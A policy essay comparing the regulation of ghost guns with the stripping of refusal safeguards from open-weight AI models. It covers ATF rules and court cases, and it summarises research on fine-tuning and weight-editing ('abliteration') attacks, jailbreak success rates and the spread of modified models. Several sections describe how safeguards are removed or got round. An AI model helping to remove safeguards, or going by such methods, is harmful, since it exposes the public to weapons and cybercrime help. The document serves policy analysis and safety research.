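# Governing the removal of AI safeguards: lessons from the regulation of home-made firearms

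## Home-made guns, open-weight models and the gap in the law

A privately made firearm is a gun completed or assembled by someone other than a licensed manufacturer, usually at home. One without a serial number is known as a ghost gun, and police cannot trace it to a first buyer. US federal law lets people make guns for their own use, but few did until the 2000s, when companies began selling nearly finished gun parts to anyone who ordered them. Legislators, regulators and courts have been trying out controls ever since.

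Open-weight AI models raise a similar problem. Their developers publish the files that make up the model, and anyone can download, run and change them. Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with a copy can privately train it to stop refusing. In both cases, the main safety control applies when the product leaves its maker, and a private person can finish the gun or alter the model afterwards, when that control no longer applies. How far gun law is a useful guide to regulating models depends on how each works.

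### What federal law asks of gun sellers

The Gun Control Act of 1968 regulates guns mainly through the businesses that make and sell them. *18 USC 923* forbids anyone to make, import or deal in firearms as a business without a licence, and applicants must supply a photograph and fingerprints. Licensed manufacturers and importers put a serial number on every gun, and all licensed businesses log each gun that enters or leaves their stock. Since 1993 they have also had to run background checks on unlicensed customers, according to *Ghost Guns*, a guide on The Smoking Gun, a website run by the gun-control group Everytown. The checks are meant to stop sales to people legally barred from having guns, such as those with felony convictions.

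Police recover a gun when they take it in connection with a suspected crime and enter it in their records. They can then ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that enforces these laws, to trace it by its serial number. Federal law prohibits a national register of gun owners, so ATF starts with the manufacturer and follows the number down the supply chain to the dealer who first sold the gun to the public. Dealers keep their own sales records and hand them to ATF only when they go out of business, as Parsons (2026) explains in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*. Even then, ATF can search the records by serial number but not by name. Investigators therefore have almost no way to start tracing a gun that has no serial number.

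Congress chose one of a gun's many parts to carry these duties. The U.S. Code (2024) defines a "firearm" as a weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, a weapon that can readily be converted to do so, or "the frame or receiver of any such weapon". The frame of a handgun, or the receiver of a rifle or shotgun, is the core structure that holds the firing mechanism. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *California’s Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024) compares it to the chassis of a car. A frame sold on its own counts in law as a gun, so it needs a serial number and the buyer needs a background check. Most other parts, such as barrels and slides, carry no such duties. This is an efficient way to regulate because officials watch the one part that every builder needs and leave the rest of the parts trade alone.

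The duties fall on licensed businesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that people who may legally have guns can make them for their own use without marking them. Some states have stricter rules. For decades this freedom troubled few people, partly because a hobbyist could build a rifle around a receiver that had a serial number and was bought from a dealer after a background check. Such a rifle is a privately made firearm but not a ghost gun. A factory pistol whose serial number a thief has filed off is not a ghost gun either, because it originated in the regulated trade.

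### The unfinished frame

The trouble arose because the statute doesn't say when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a frame. ATF decided this product by product. According to *Ghost guns* (Wintemute, 2021), the agency at first exempted a part only if its own experts would need more than an hour to finish it. From about the mid-2000s, it relaxed this test and published guidance for manufacturers on how close to a finished receiver their products could be.

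Manufacturers sold nearly finished frames and receivers, which the trade called "80%", a figure with no legal meaning. They treated these as ordinary pieces of metal or plastic, which by that reading required no licence, serial numbers, background checks or sales records. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention quotes one company's advertisement for a pistol frame "designed to straddle the line between an ATF firearm classification" and a do-it-yourself project. Companies shipped such products directly to customers' homes. A federal rule proposed in July 2026 would extend home delivery to finished guns (Miller 2026, *Guns could be shipped directly to homes under major rule change*).

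The 2013 mass shooting in Santa Monica, California, illustrates the gap. The gunman, a young man, had tried to buy a gun in 2011, but the state's background check stopped the sale. Investigators believed that he put together his rifle at home from separately bought parts, including an unfinished receiver. The check had blocked the sale as intended but did not keep him from getting a gun.

Some people doubt that the gap was serious. The Congressional Research Service records the view that serial numbers matter less to investigations than officials suggest and that more marking requirements would be a needless burden. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, said it had seen no credible evidence of a significant problem. The recovery figures have since made the Foundation's position hard to defend, though they reflect police activity as well as crime. In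 2022 a federal rule brought many kits and unfinished frames under the definition of a firearm. It did not outlaw making guns at home, as the Justice Department stressed in its questions and answers on the subject.

### Kits, milling machines and printers

People without a licence now get a finished gun in one of three main ways, and the law can regulate each at a different point.

A parts kit is a set of parts, usually including an unfinished frame, that a company sells for completing a gun at home. Before kits, home building took skill. *Privately Made Firearms*, a chapter of ATF's 2022 assessment of the gun trade, reports that makers in the 1980s and 1990s needed metalworking equipment and knew few places to find parts, and that their guns often performed worse than factory ones. Sales of unfinished rifle receivers began to spread on the West Coast in 2009, and ATF notes that the timing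 fits a California law restricting assault weapons. Pistol kits followed, aimed at buyers with limited skills and ordinary tools. According to The Smoking Gun, dozens of companies sold such kits and parts, some on a large scale. Court documents show that one company sold more than 200,000 kits into California in about six years. Because kits are physical products sold by companies with names and bank accounts, a regulator who can find the seller can do a good deal about them.

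A computer-controlled milling machine carves a part out of solid material. Factories have used such machines since the 1950s, but the first desktop model for home gun-making went on sale in 2014. The early desktop models finished receivers that were sold nearly complete, so their users still depended on the sellers of those parts. In 2021 ATF proposed to regulate unfinished receivers, and one manufacturer then began to market a machine that could start from a plain block of aluminium. Its owner no longer needed to buy a gun-specific part to make a receiver, which left the machine and its software for the law to regulate.

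3D printers take this further. They build objects in layers from a digital design, and home models are cheap general-purpose tools that people buy for many purposes. Printed guns drew national attention in 2013, when a self-described crypto-anarchist put files for a plastic pistol online. Early printed guns were unreliable. The Smoking Gun describes how builders now more often print only the frame or receiver and add factory-made metal parts. The design file, rather than the printer or its plastic, marks the owner out as a gun-maker, and a file is far harder to track than a kit.

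Many of the ghost guns police have recovered over the past decade were made from kits, without a printer. But the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention reported in 2024 that the market was shifting towards printers and milling machines, and some former sellers of frames had begun to offer printing files along with the remaining parts. ATF also counts conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, as privately made firearms, and people can print those too.

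### Models that anyone can download

The printed gun is the most similar of the three to an AI model, because it begins as a file and a model remains one. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer sets them through training, by running the model on vast quantities of examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the output improves. For a leading model this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare.

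Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let users send it requests. Others publish the weights for download. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released such open-weight models. People often call these models "open source", though most come without the training code or data and some carry restrictive licences. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models.

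A finished model can still be changed by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers themselves use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Anything that stops a model from helping with such requests is called a safeguard. Refusal training is a safeguard built into the model's weights. Other safeguards operate outside the model, including filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and monitoring that detects patterns of misuse.

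Downloading a model weakens both kinds of safeguard. The filters and the monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they are not included in the download, and if the release includes filtering code, the user can delete it. The refusal training is part of the weights, but the user now controls those and can reverse the training by further fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly. This is called safeguard removal. A modified model is a copy that someone other than the developer has changed, and safeguard removal produces one kind. The released model it was made from is its base model. Not every user has the skill or the wish to remove safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues see the danger in the few who are highly motivated.

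A company that runs its own model can read suspicious requests, close an account or correct a fault for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model has little chance of noticing misuse, because a downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine or rented server, where the developer can't see the questions or answers. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and the old version can't be recalled. Hosts, the websites that store models for download, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse. Someone determined can still find a copy that another user saved or uploaded elsewhere.

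### How far the comparison goes

The two fields line up at four points, though at none of them exactly.

| Home-made guns | Open-weight models | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Frame or receiver, the core part that federal law regulates as a gun | Base model | A bare frame cannot fire; a base model works from the day of its release |
| Finishing work on an unfinished frame | Safeguard removal | Finishing adds a function; removal takes away a restraint |
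| Kit seller | Host | Kits serve one purpose; hosts store models for every purpose |
| Serial number | Model provenance, a record of which base model a copy came from and who changed it | An engraved number stays on one object; a record has to follow every copy |

The difference in finishing work matters most for regulation. Gun regulators could set a legal threshold based on how much work it took to turn a part into a working gun. They couldn't set a similar threshold for an open-weight model, because any dangerous knowledge it contains is already there at release, and only its training to refuse requests keeps that knowledge from the user.

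Models are also easier to copy than guns. Each ghost gun requires its own frame, parts and hours of work. Wintemute mentions a Florida man convicted of making more than 200, a large number for one maker. A person who strips the safeguards from a model does the work once and can then copy the result at almost no cost. When police seize a gun, they take it out of use and learn something from it, and years of recoveries have given researchers a rough measure of the problem. Seizing a laptop removes one copy of a model and gives little indication of how many others exist.

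Border controls help restrict guns but barely restrict model weights. Federal rules covered imports of unfinished frames even while the frames were unregulated inside the United States, and customs officers could stop a shipment. Weights cross borders as fast as any other download, and several of the leading developers are outside American jurisdiction.

Modified models also have far more lawful uses than ghost guns do. Some hobbyists make guns at home, a tradition older than the 1968 Act, but fine-tuning is the normal way to prepare an open-weight model for use. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting one to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Running a model locally keeps sensitive data off other companies' servers, and outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed. A rule against modification in general would affect all of these people,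 and once the weights are public it is hard to tell them apart from the few who mean harm.

A law regulating AI models would be easier to defend under the Constitution than one regulating home-made guns, because no right to arms covers a model. The Supreme Court upheld the 2022 federal rule in March 2025, but it decided only that ATF had the authority to issue it. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, held that the same rule violates the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms, as Reuters reported in *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). His order protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and only for some of the company's products. O'Connor also found the rule too vague to satisfy due process, and a law against models that users can "readily" modify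 would face the same objection. Limits on publishing model weights may also raise free-speech claims, as limits on publishing gun files do.

High training costs also help the regulator. A hobbyist with the right machine can make a gun from raw metal, but cannot afford to train a leading model. Every modified model descends from a base model that a well-funded organisation chose to release, so control before release could in principle achieve more than it ever could with guns, though control after release can achieve much less.

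American authorities have tried several kinds of control on home-made guns, and each has a possible counterpart for AI models. They have redefined a gun's core part to include unfinished frames; the counterpart would be duties on base models. They have required serial numbers, where a model would need a provenance record. Some design controls make a pistol harder to convert or prevent a printer from printing gun parts. The equivalent for models is tamper resistance, the effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards by changing its weights. Cities, states and victims have sued kit companies, but Bengio and colleagues observe that it remains unclear who should be held responsible for a harmful modification to a model. Legislatures have also created offences for sharing gun files or possessing unmarked guns. Two further options for models, limits on releasing weights at all and defences outside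 the model, have no close parallel in gun law.

Any of these controls can fail through displacement, when makers or users move from a controlled source to an uncontrolled one. For example, the milling machine that no longer needed an unfinished receiver went on sale after ATF proposed its rule but before the rule took effect.

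## What safeguard removal takes and how far modified models have spread

Someone who buys an unfinished pistol frame still has to drill it and fit the other parts, and the gun may not work. Modifying a downloaded model so that it refuses nothing takes much less work. For many models it now takes minutes on an ordinary computer, and people can skip even that step by downloading a copy that someone else has modified.

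### Why refusal comes off easily

Developers train a language model in stages. During the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and absorbs a good deal of chemistry, biology and programming. Refusal training, which comes late, changes how the model responds to a request but leaves its knowledge of chemistry intact, partly because ordinary users want that knowledge.

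To reverse refusal training by fine-tuning, a person trains the model on requests paired with helpful answers until it answers that way in general. Direct editing, which practitioners call "abliteration", costs less because it involves no further training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that refusals in many models depend on one pattern of internal activity, and that changing the weights to suppress this pattern removes most refusals at once.

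People can also remove safeguards by accident. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes weakened a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may make it less safe without noticing. A law that punished every loss of safeguards would also apply to that company.

### What removal changes and what it leaves alone

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of removing safeguards from two families of models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models ranged in size from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights). The researchers fine-tuned each model on only 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Separately, they edited the weights of every model except the largest, which their equipment could not handle.

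They then ran three tests on the original and modified versions. About 1,100 harmful requests concerning biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks tested whether a model would comply. Nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions, harmless in themselves but close to weapons-related knowledge, tested what it knew. A hundred trivia questions tested the general quality of its answers.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests, while the modified versions complied with up to 95%. One original 70-billion-parameter model complied far more often than the others, even with its safeguards in place. Removing safeguards hardly changed the models' knowledge of biology. With or without them, the smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%. The effect on general quality depended on the removal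 method. Fine-tuned models scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse on trivia, with smaller losses among the larger models, while directly edited models did about as well as the originals.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by knowledge to estimate how much dangerous help a user could get. For example, a model that answers 80% of the knowledge questions correctly but complies with only 5% of harmful requests would score 0.04. If removing its safeguards raised compliance to 90%, it would score 0.72. They call the difference the safety gap, and it widened with model size in both families.

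The reason is that bigger models know more, not that their safeguards are removed more completely. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models already in circulation on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for a handful of unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied about as often as others with 70 billion.

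The safety gap is a rough measure, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than solving a real weapons problem, so the score may overstate the danger. The models also date from 2024, and today's contain a good deal more knowledge. Still, with safeguards in place, the estimated danger stayed roughly flat as the Llama models got larger, so a developer who tests only the intact version would miss most of the dangerous capability that a release makes available.

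### From specialist work to a free tool

Early efforts to remove safeguards cost little, though more than they would now. Sokhansanj recounts how one team, using 2024 technology, stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another used 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly every request it had previously refused. Both teams knew how to train models. Editing a model directly took less computing, but until late 2025 it still required a working knowledge of the model's internals, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of modified models on public websites.

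Then a programmer released a free tool that automates the editing, much as kits made it easier to build guns at home. 10a Labs counted about 89 new modified models a month in the 22 months before the release. In the four and a half months after it, the count rose to about 338 a month, and the number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The Financial Times tried the tool in May 2026 and removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, carried by The Irish Times. The modified model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In tests with Alice, an AI security company, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details.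 The tool's developer told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, a newer Google model, within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that direct editing is a known problem for every open model.

Those tests were demonstrations that reported a few striking answers but no success rate. Alice had published a more systematic trial the month before. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes how the company used the same tool to remove safeguards from six models, then gave each 110 dangerous prompts on subjects from biological weapons to phishing. The modified models complied with 96% to 100% of the prompts. One of them had refused every prompt before the removal and refused none afterwards, which suggests that strong refusal training gives little protection against direct editing. Alice sells safety testing and has an interest in alarming results,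 but its figures are close to what Dombrowski and colleagues found. A high compliance rate doesn't mean that the answers were correct.

In July 2026 counter-terrorism specialists reported a pilot test that compared modified models with intact ones. They graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. They tried each prompt once, without following up or using tricks to get round a refusal. The testers also varied the stated purpose, so the same request might come from someone who wanted to cause harm, gave no reason or claimed to be a researcher.

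Two of the 27 were modified models that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests, though two models are a very small sample. Across the whole pilot, the models fully refused only 57% of requests, and about a third of responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would have turned up. When the user claimed to be doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. In another 15% of responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the testers' list, which is too few to rank models with much confidence, but it does show that a model with its safeguards in place is not always safe.

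The size of the largest open-weight models is still something of an obstacle. They have more than a trillion parameters and won't run on a home computer, and removing their safeguards is less certain to work and can damage the model. But researchers have achieved targeted removal on a trillion-parameter model, and anyone who rents enough hardware could offer the modified model to the public as an online service.

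### How many modified models there are

Nearly all counts of modified models cover Hugging Face, the main host for open-weight models. The totals differ mainly because the counts include different things. Sokhansanj searched names and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", and also for "roleplay", which brings in models whose makers may have had no interest in safeguards. Lin and colleagues inferred a model's status from its ancestry and training data. They included models that never had safeguards, such as the most popular one on their list, a base model with over 19 million downloads. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from the American broadcaster NPR published by Michigan Public, gives a figure only for directly edited models.

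| Count | What it includes | Date | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | Published August 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Model pages with tell-tale keywords | September 2025 | 8,608, with 43.1 million downloads |
| 10a Labs | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |
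| Michigan Public | Directly edited models | May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| The Irish Times | Models made with one tool, by its author's own count | May 2026 | Over 3,500, with 13 million downloads |

The count by 10a Labs is the most useful for regulation because it separates the people who remove safeguards from those who redistribute the modified models. An AI model sorted the entries and nobody checked its work by hand, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Of those who remove safeguards, 61% had published only one modified model. Other accounts then compress the models to run on home computers and upload them again, 2.4 times on average. Three accounts made 52% of these copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its uploads, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models remain elsewhere.

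Some of the trade in modified models is commercial. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned its own modified model and charges developers for access to it. The company resembles a gun-kit seller in that it has a name, published prices and customers, unlike the hobbyists who made 73 repackaged copies of its model.

Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, let alone the amount of misuse. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and that someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine each day adds to the total every time. Download counts can also understate use, because a single download can supply an online service with thousands of customers, and the counts leave out copies that people pass on privately. The 43.1 million downloads in his data were close to the total for one popular small model from Alibaba, and Hugging Face held more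 than two million models at the time. Modified models are therefore easy to find but make up a small part of what people download.

When police recover a gun, there is usually a suspected crime involved, but a download doesn't show how a model is used. Software built on modified models gives a better idea of what people want them for. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the lack of safeguards. The rest could be used for good or bad ends. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by security tools and document-processing software at 16% each.

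The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, before the automated tool came out. 10a Labs links the rise to a service that made compressed models easy to install. If that is right, convenient distribution increased use more than a larger supply of modified models did. This is relevant to whether hosts should have legal duties.

### The distance from the best closed models

How much a modified model can do depends on its base model, and the best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by looking back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177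 days behind. In May, the research group Epoch AI had put the average lag since January at four months.

The lag seems to be longer in some of the areas that matter most for safety. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, put a newer model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag grew over the summer.

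Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. None of these figures cover models that companies have built but not released.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get something similar without safeguards. A few months is not long for that work. Most modified models in circulation, however, are far less capable than the best models. 10a Labs found that 41% have between three and eight billion parameters, a size that suits laptops. Because the safety gap grows with model size, the gravest risks probably come from a small number of large modified models rather than from the thousands of small ones.

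### Whether closed models are any safer

Defenders of open release reply that closed models' safeguards can fail too. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models online, and in an early experiment researchers used OpenAI's service to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that limits on open weights would not fix the underlying weakness and might push users towards unsupervised sources.

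Users can also "jailbreak" a model by wording a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. The counter-terrorism pilot also supports the reply, since several closed models answered requests they should have refused and one open-weight model ranked among the safest.

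Closed models can give dangerous help, as the reply shows, but they differ from modified open-weight models because their developers can still intervene. OpenAI's customers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's own servers, where the company could inspect the examples, block the resulting model or withdraw the service. A jailbreak also passes through the developer's systems each time somebody uses it, so the developer has a chance to notice and stop it. Developers have no such chance when somebody removes the safeguards from an open-weight model.

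Closed models also have further safeguards around them, which appear to make a difference. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tried simple ways of getting round refusals in simulated attacks. These worked on GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time and never on the safeguarded versions of Claude, Anthropic's closed model. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison needs to be repeated independently. AISI's experience is at least consistent with the result. Safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, and when a DeepSeek model refused a task, the testers usually just had to ask again.

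If leading open-weight models already refuse so little, a rule against removing safeguards would address only part of the problem, because an attacker who can get what he wants from the unmodified model has no reason to modify it.

### Evidence of harm

The clearest evidence concerns image generators. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Offenders already use them on a scale that investigators can see, so recognizing the harm doesn't require forecasts about more capable models.

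The evidence about language models mostly shows what is on offer and what people intend to do with it. Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI web applications and found that 52 ran on models without safeguards. Some offered help with hacking or malicious code, and others sold erotic role-play, in some cases involving children. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial crime chatbots. The study didn't trace particular frauds or break-ins to any of these services.

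The evidence on violence is even thinner. Michigan Public's report mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to work out the explosives needed to destroy a building, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended the automated removal tool to someone planning scam calls. Neither anecdote includes a completed crime. The specialists behind the counter-terrorism pilot have recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to over 70 deaths, but their tally covers all kinds of AI tools and doesn't show how many were modified. People have also used popular closed chatbots to plan mass violence.

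Lawful use is just as hard to measure. Alice's chief executive mentions security research and catching criminals, and a counter-terrorism researcher suggests that police could use modified models to simulate attacks. The removal tool's author compares a model to a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what models may discuss. No survey has yet measured what share of users have any of these purposes.

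The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that modified models are harmless, because developers can't see how people use them. A shooting often leaves behind a bullet, a casing or the gun, but a fraudulent email or a piece of malware may contain nothing that shows which model wrote it.

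## Regulating the core part: unfinished frames and base models

In 2022 ATF tried to control home-made guns at the point of sale. It widened the definition of the core part, so that sellers of kits and unfinished frames would have the same duties as sellers of finished guns. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and anyone trying to define a regulated AI model will face many of the same arguments.

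### The 2022 rule

ATF's rule interprets two clauses of the 1968 Act to include unfinished items. The clause on whole guns covers a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. The clause on parts covers the frame or receiver of such a weapon and doesn't mention conversion. Under the rule, a parts kit counts as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and a partly complete frame counts as a frame if somebody can readily finish it.

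Much then depends on the word "readily". TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) sets out ATF's eight factors for judging it: time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of other parts, expense, scope (how much of the item has to change) and feasibility (whether the work would ruin it). ATF can also consider other factors. It gave the eight no weights and set no cut-off like the one hour it had once used.

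The rule does not cover raw material, such as a block of metal or liquid plastic. A casting or printed body can count as a frame once it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon. ATF may also consider what the seller supplies with the item, including instructions, advertising and jigs (guides that hold a part and show where to drill). A piece of plastic that is unregulated on its own can therefore count as a firearm when a company sells it with a jig.

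Once an item counts as a firearm, the seller must meet the ordinary requirements for a licence, serial numbers and background checks. According to the Department of Justice's August 2022 press release *Frame and Receiver Rule Goes into Effect*, licensed businesses must keep their sales records for as long as they hold a licence, whereas previously they could destroy them after 20 years. Dealers must also have a serial number put on any unmarked gun they take into stock.

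California and the gun-control group Giffords thought the rule was too weak. ATF treated some partly complete receivers for AR-15-type rifles as firearms only if the seller included the tools or jigs to finish them, even though customers could buy those separately. A federal judge in California found this distinction arbitrary in February 2024. The Ninth Circuit appeals court dismissed the case in August 2026, as Stempel (2026) reported in *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge*. All three judges agreed that California and Giffords had not shown that the rule harmed them, and that they could not sue over speculation that wrongdoers would exploit a loophole. The court did not decide whether the distinction made sense, and it still gives sellers an obvious way round the rule.

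### What the Supreme Court decided

Gun owners, sellers and advocacy groups challenged the rule in Texas, in the case that became *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Judge O'Connor struck the rule down nationwide in 2023, and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, largely agreed with him. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 26 March 2025 by seven votes to two.

The challengers attacked the rule as a whole, before ATF applied it to any of their products. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, therefore asked only whether the Act could cover any of the kits and unfinished frames the rule described. If it covered some of them, the challenge failed.

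Gorsuch's main example was Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which a person could assemble into a pistol in about 20 minutes with basic tools, according to the gun-news site AmmoLand. The challengers said that a box of parts was not yet a weapon. Gorsuch replied that "weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for something people make for a purpose, and that speakers often use such words before the thing is finished. Someone may call an unfinished manuscript a novel, or a flat-pack box a table. The statute itself counts a starter gun, which fires only blanks, as a weapon that could be converted to fire live rounds.

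Gorsuch applied the same reasoning to frames. In ordinary speech, a pistol frame that needs only a few holes drilled and some surplus plastic removed is already a frame. ATF had treated some unfinished frames as frames for decades. Gorsuch accepted that other products might be too unfinished to count, and left them for later cases.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had written "may readily be converted" into the clause on weapons but left it out of the clause on frames, so an unfinished frame did not count as a frame. He also worried about other statutes that refer to frames and receivers, such as the law on machine guns, where a loose reading might lead to ordinary rifle parts being classified as machine guns. The majority noted that the government disclaimed that reading.

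The majority required the challengers to show that the rule was invalid in all its applications. Justice Samuel Alito objected to this test because he thought the parties had not properly argued whether such a demanding standard should apply.

Thomas has a point about the wording, since legislators who use a phrase in one clause and omit it from the next usually do so deliberately. But his reading would have let sellers avoid the law by leaving a few minutes of drilling to the customer, which is roughly how the trade in unfinished frames had worked.

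Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that people acting in good faith might struggle to know whether certain unfinished products were firearms, according to *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-or-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional*, a blog post by Sightmark, a maker of rifle sights.

The Supreme Court decided only what the Act covers. When the Fifth Circuit (2025) sent the case back to O'Connor, it quoted the holding that the Act lets ATF regulate "some weapon parts kits and unfinished frames or receivers". Nobody had asked the justices whether the rule respected the right to bear arms or was clear enough to obey, and both sides later agreed that these questions were still open.

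### The ruling of August 2026

Most of the challengers stopped pursuing their claims after the Supreme Court's decision. But Defense Distributed, which sells unfinished frames and milling machines, and the Second Amendment Foundation continued with constitutional arguments. Judge O'Connor ruled for them on 17 August 2026.

O'Connor first held that the definitions were too vague for the Fifth Amendment, which requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. According to Josh C in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, O'Connor wrote that the eight-factor test came down to "guesswork and intuition" because it gave the factors no weights and set no threshold. He also found "clearly identifiable" too vague, saying it placed the line at some unknown point between a block of metal and a finished gun.

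Jigs and advertisements made the problem worse. Crump (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-and-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional in Defense Distributed Case*, reports that ATF's freedom to consider these materials was a major issue. Because of that freedom, a maker can't tell whether the law covers an object by examining the object alone.

ATF had defended its standard with older court decisions, including a 1970 Fifth Circuit decision. Defense Distributed (2025) replied in a court filing that ATF itself conceded the 1970 court had not considered this question. The government still has a strong answer in the statute, because Congress used the word "readily" in the Act in 1968 without listing ways to judge it. If an undefined "readily" is too vague when ATF lists eight ways to judge it, the Act's use of the word looks at least as vulnerable. O'Connor's objection is stronger against ATF's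 own additions, which are the term "clearly identifiable" and the use of advertising.

O'Connor applied the test from *Bruen*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision, to the Second Amendment question. Under that test, if the amendment's text covers some conduct, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. He found that the text covers making and repairing a gun for personal use. The government compared the 2022 rule to colonial laws that required safety tests of gun barrels and to old laws on storing gunpowder. O'Connor rejected both comparisons because those laws were meant to prevent accidents, while the rule is meant to help police trace guns and to keep guns from people barred from having them. NRA-ILA's *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era “Frame or Receiver”* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle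 Association, quotes his view that making one's own guns was "common and indeed foundational" in early America.

The challengers lost their three claims under administrative law. Crump explains that O'Connor accepted ATF's reasons for changing its position, which included new technology and crime data. To fix the faults O'Connor found, ATF would therefore need a clearer definition rather than a better explanation, and on O'Connor's reading of history even a clearer definition might not be enough.

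The injunction protects only Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the Foundation's members, and the rule still applies to everyone else. Cat Outdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* says that future members are protected too. The injunction covers four of Defense Distributed's products. One is a nearly finished frame for the M1911 pistol, and the other three belong to the company's G80 line: a kit, a receiver that the buyer has to complete, and a grip module.

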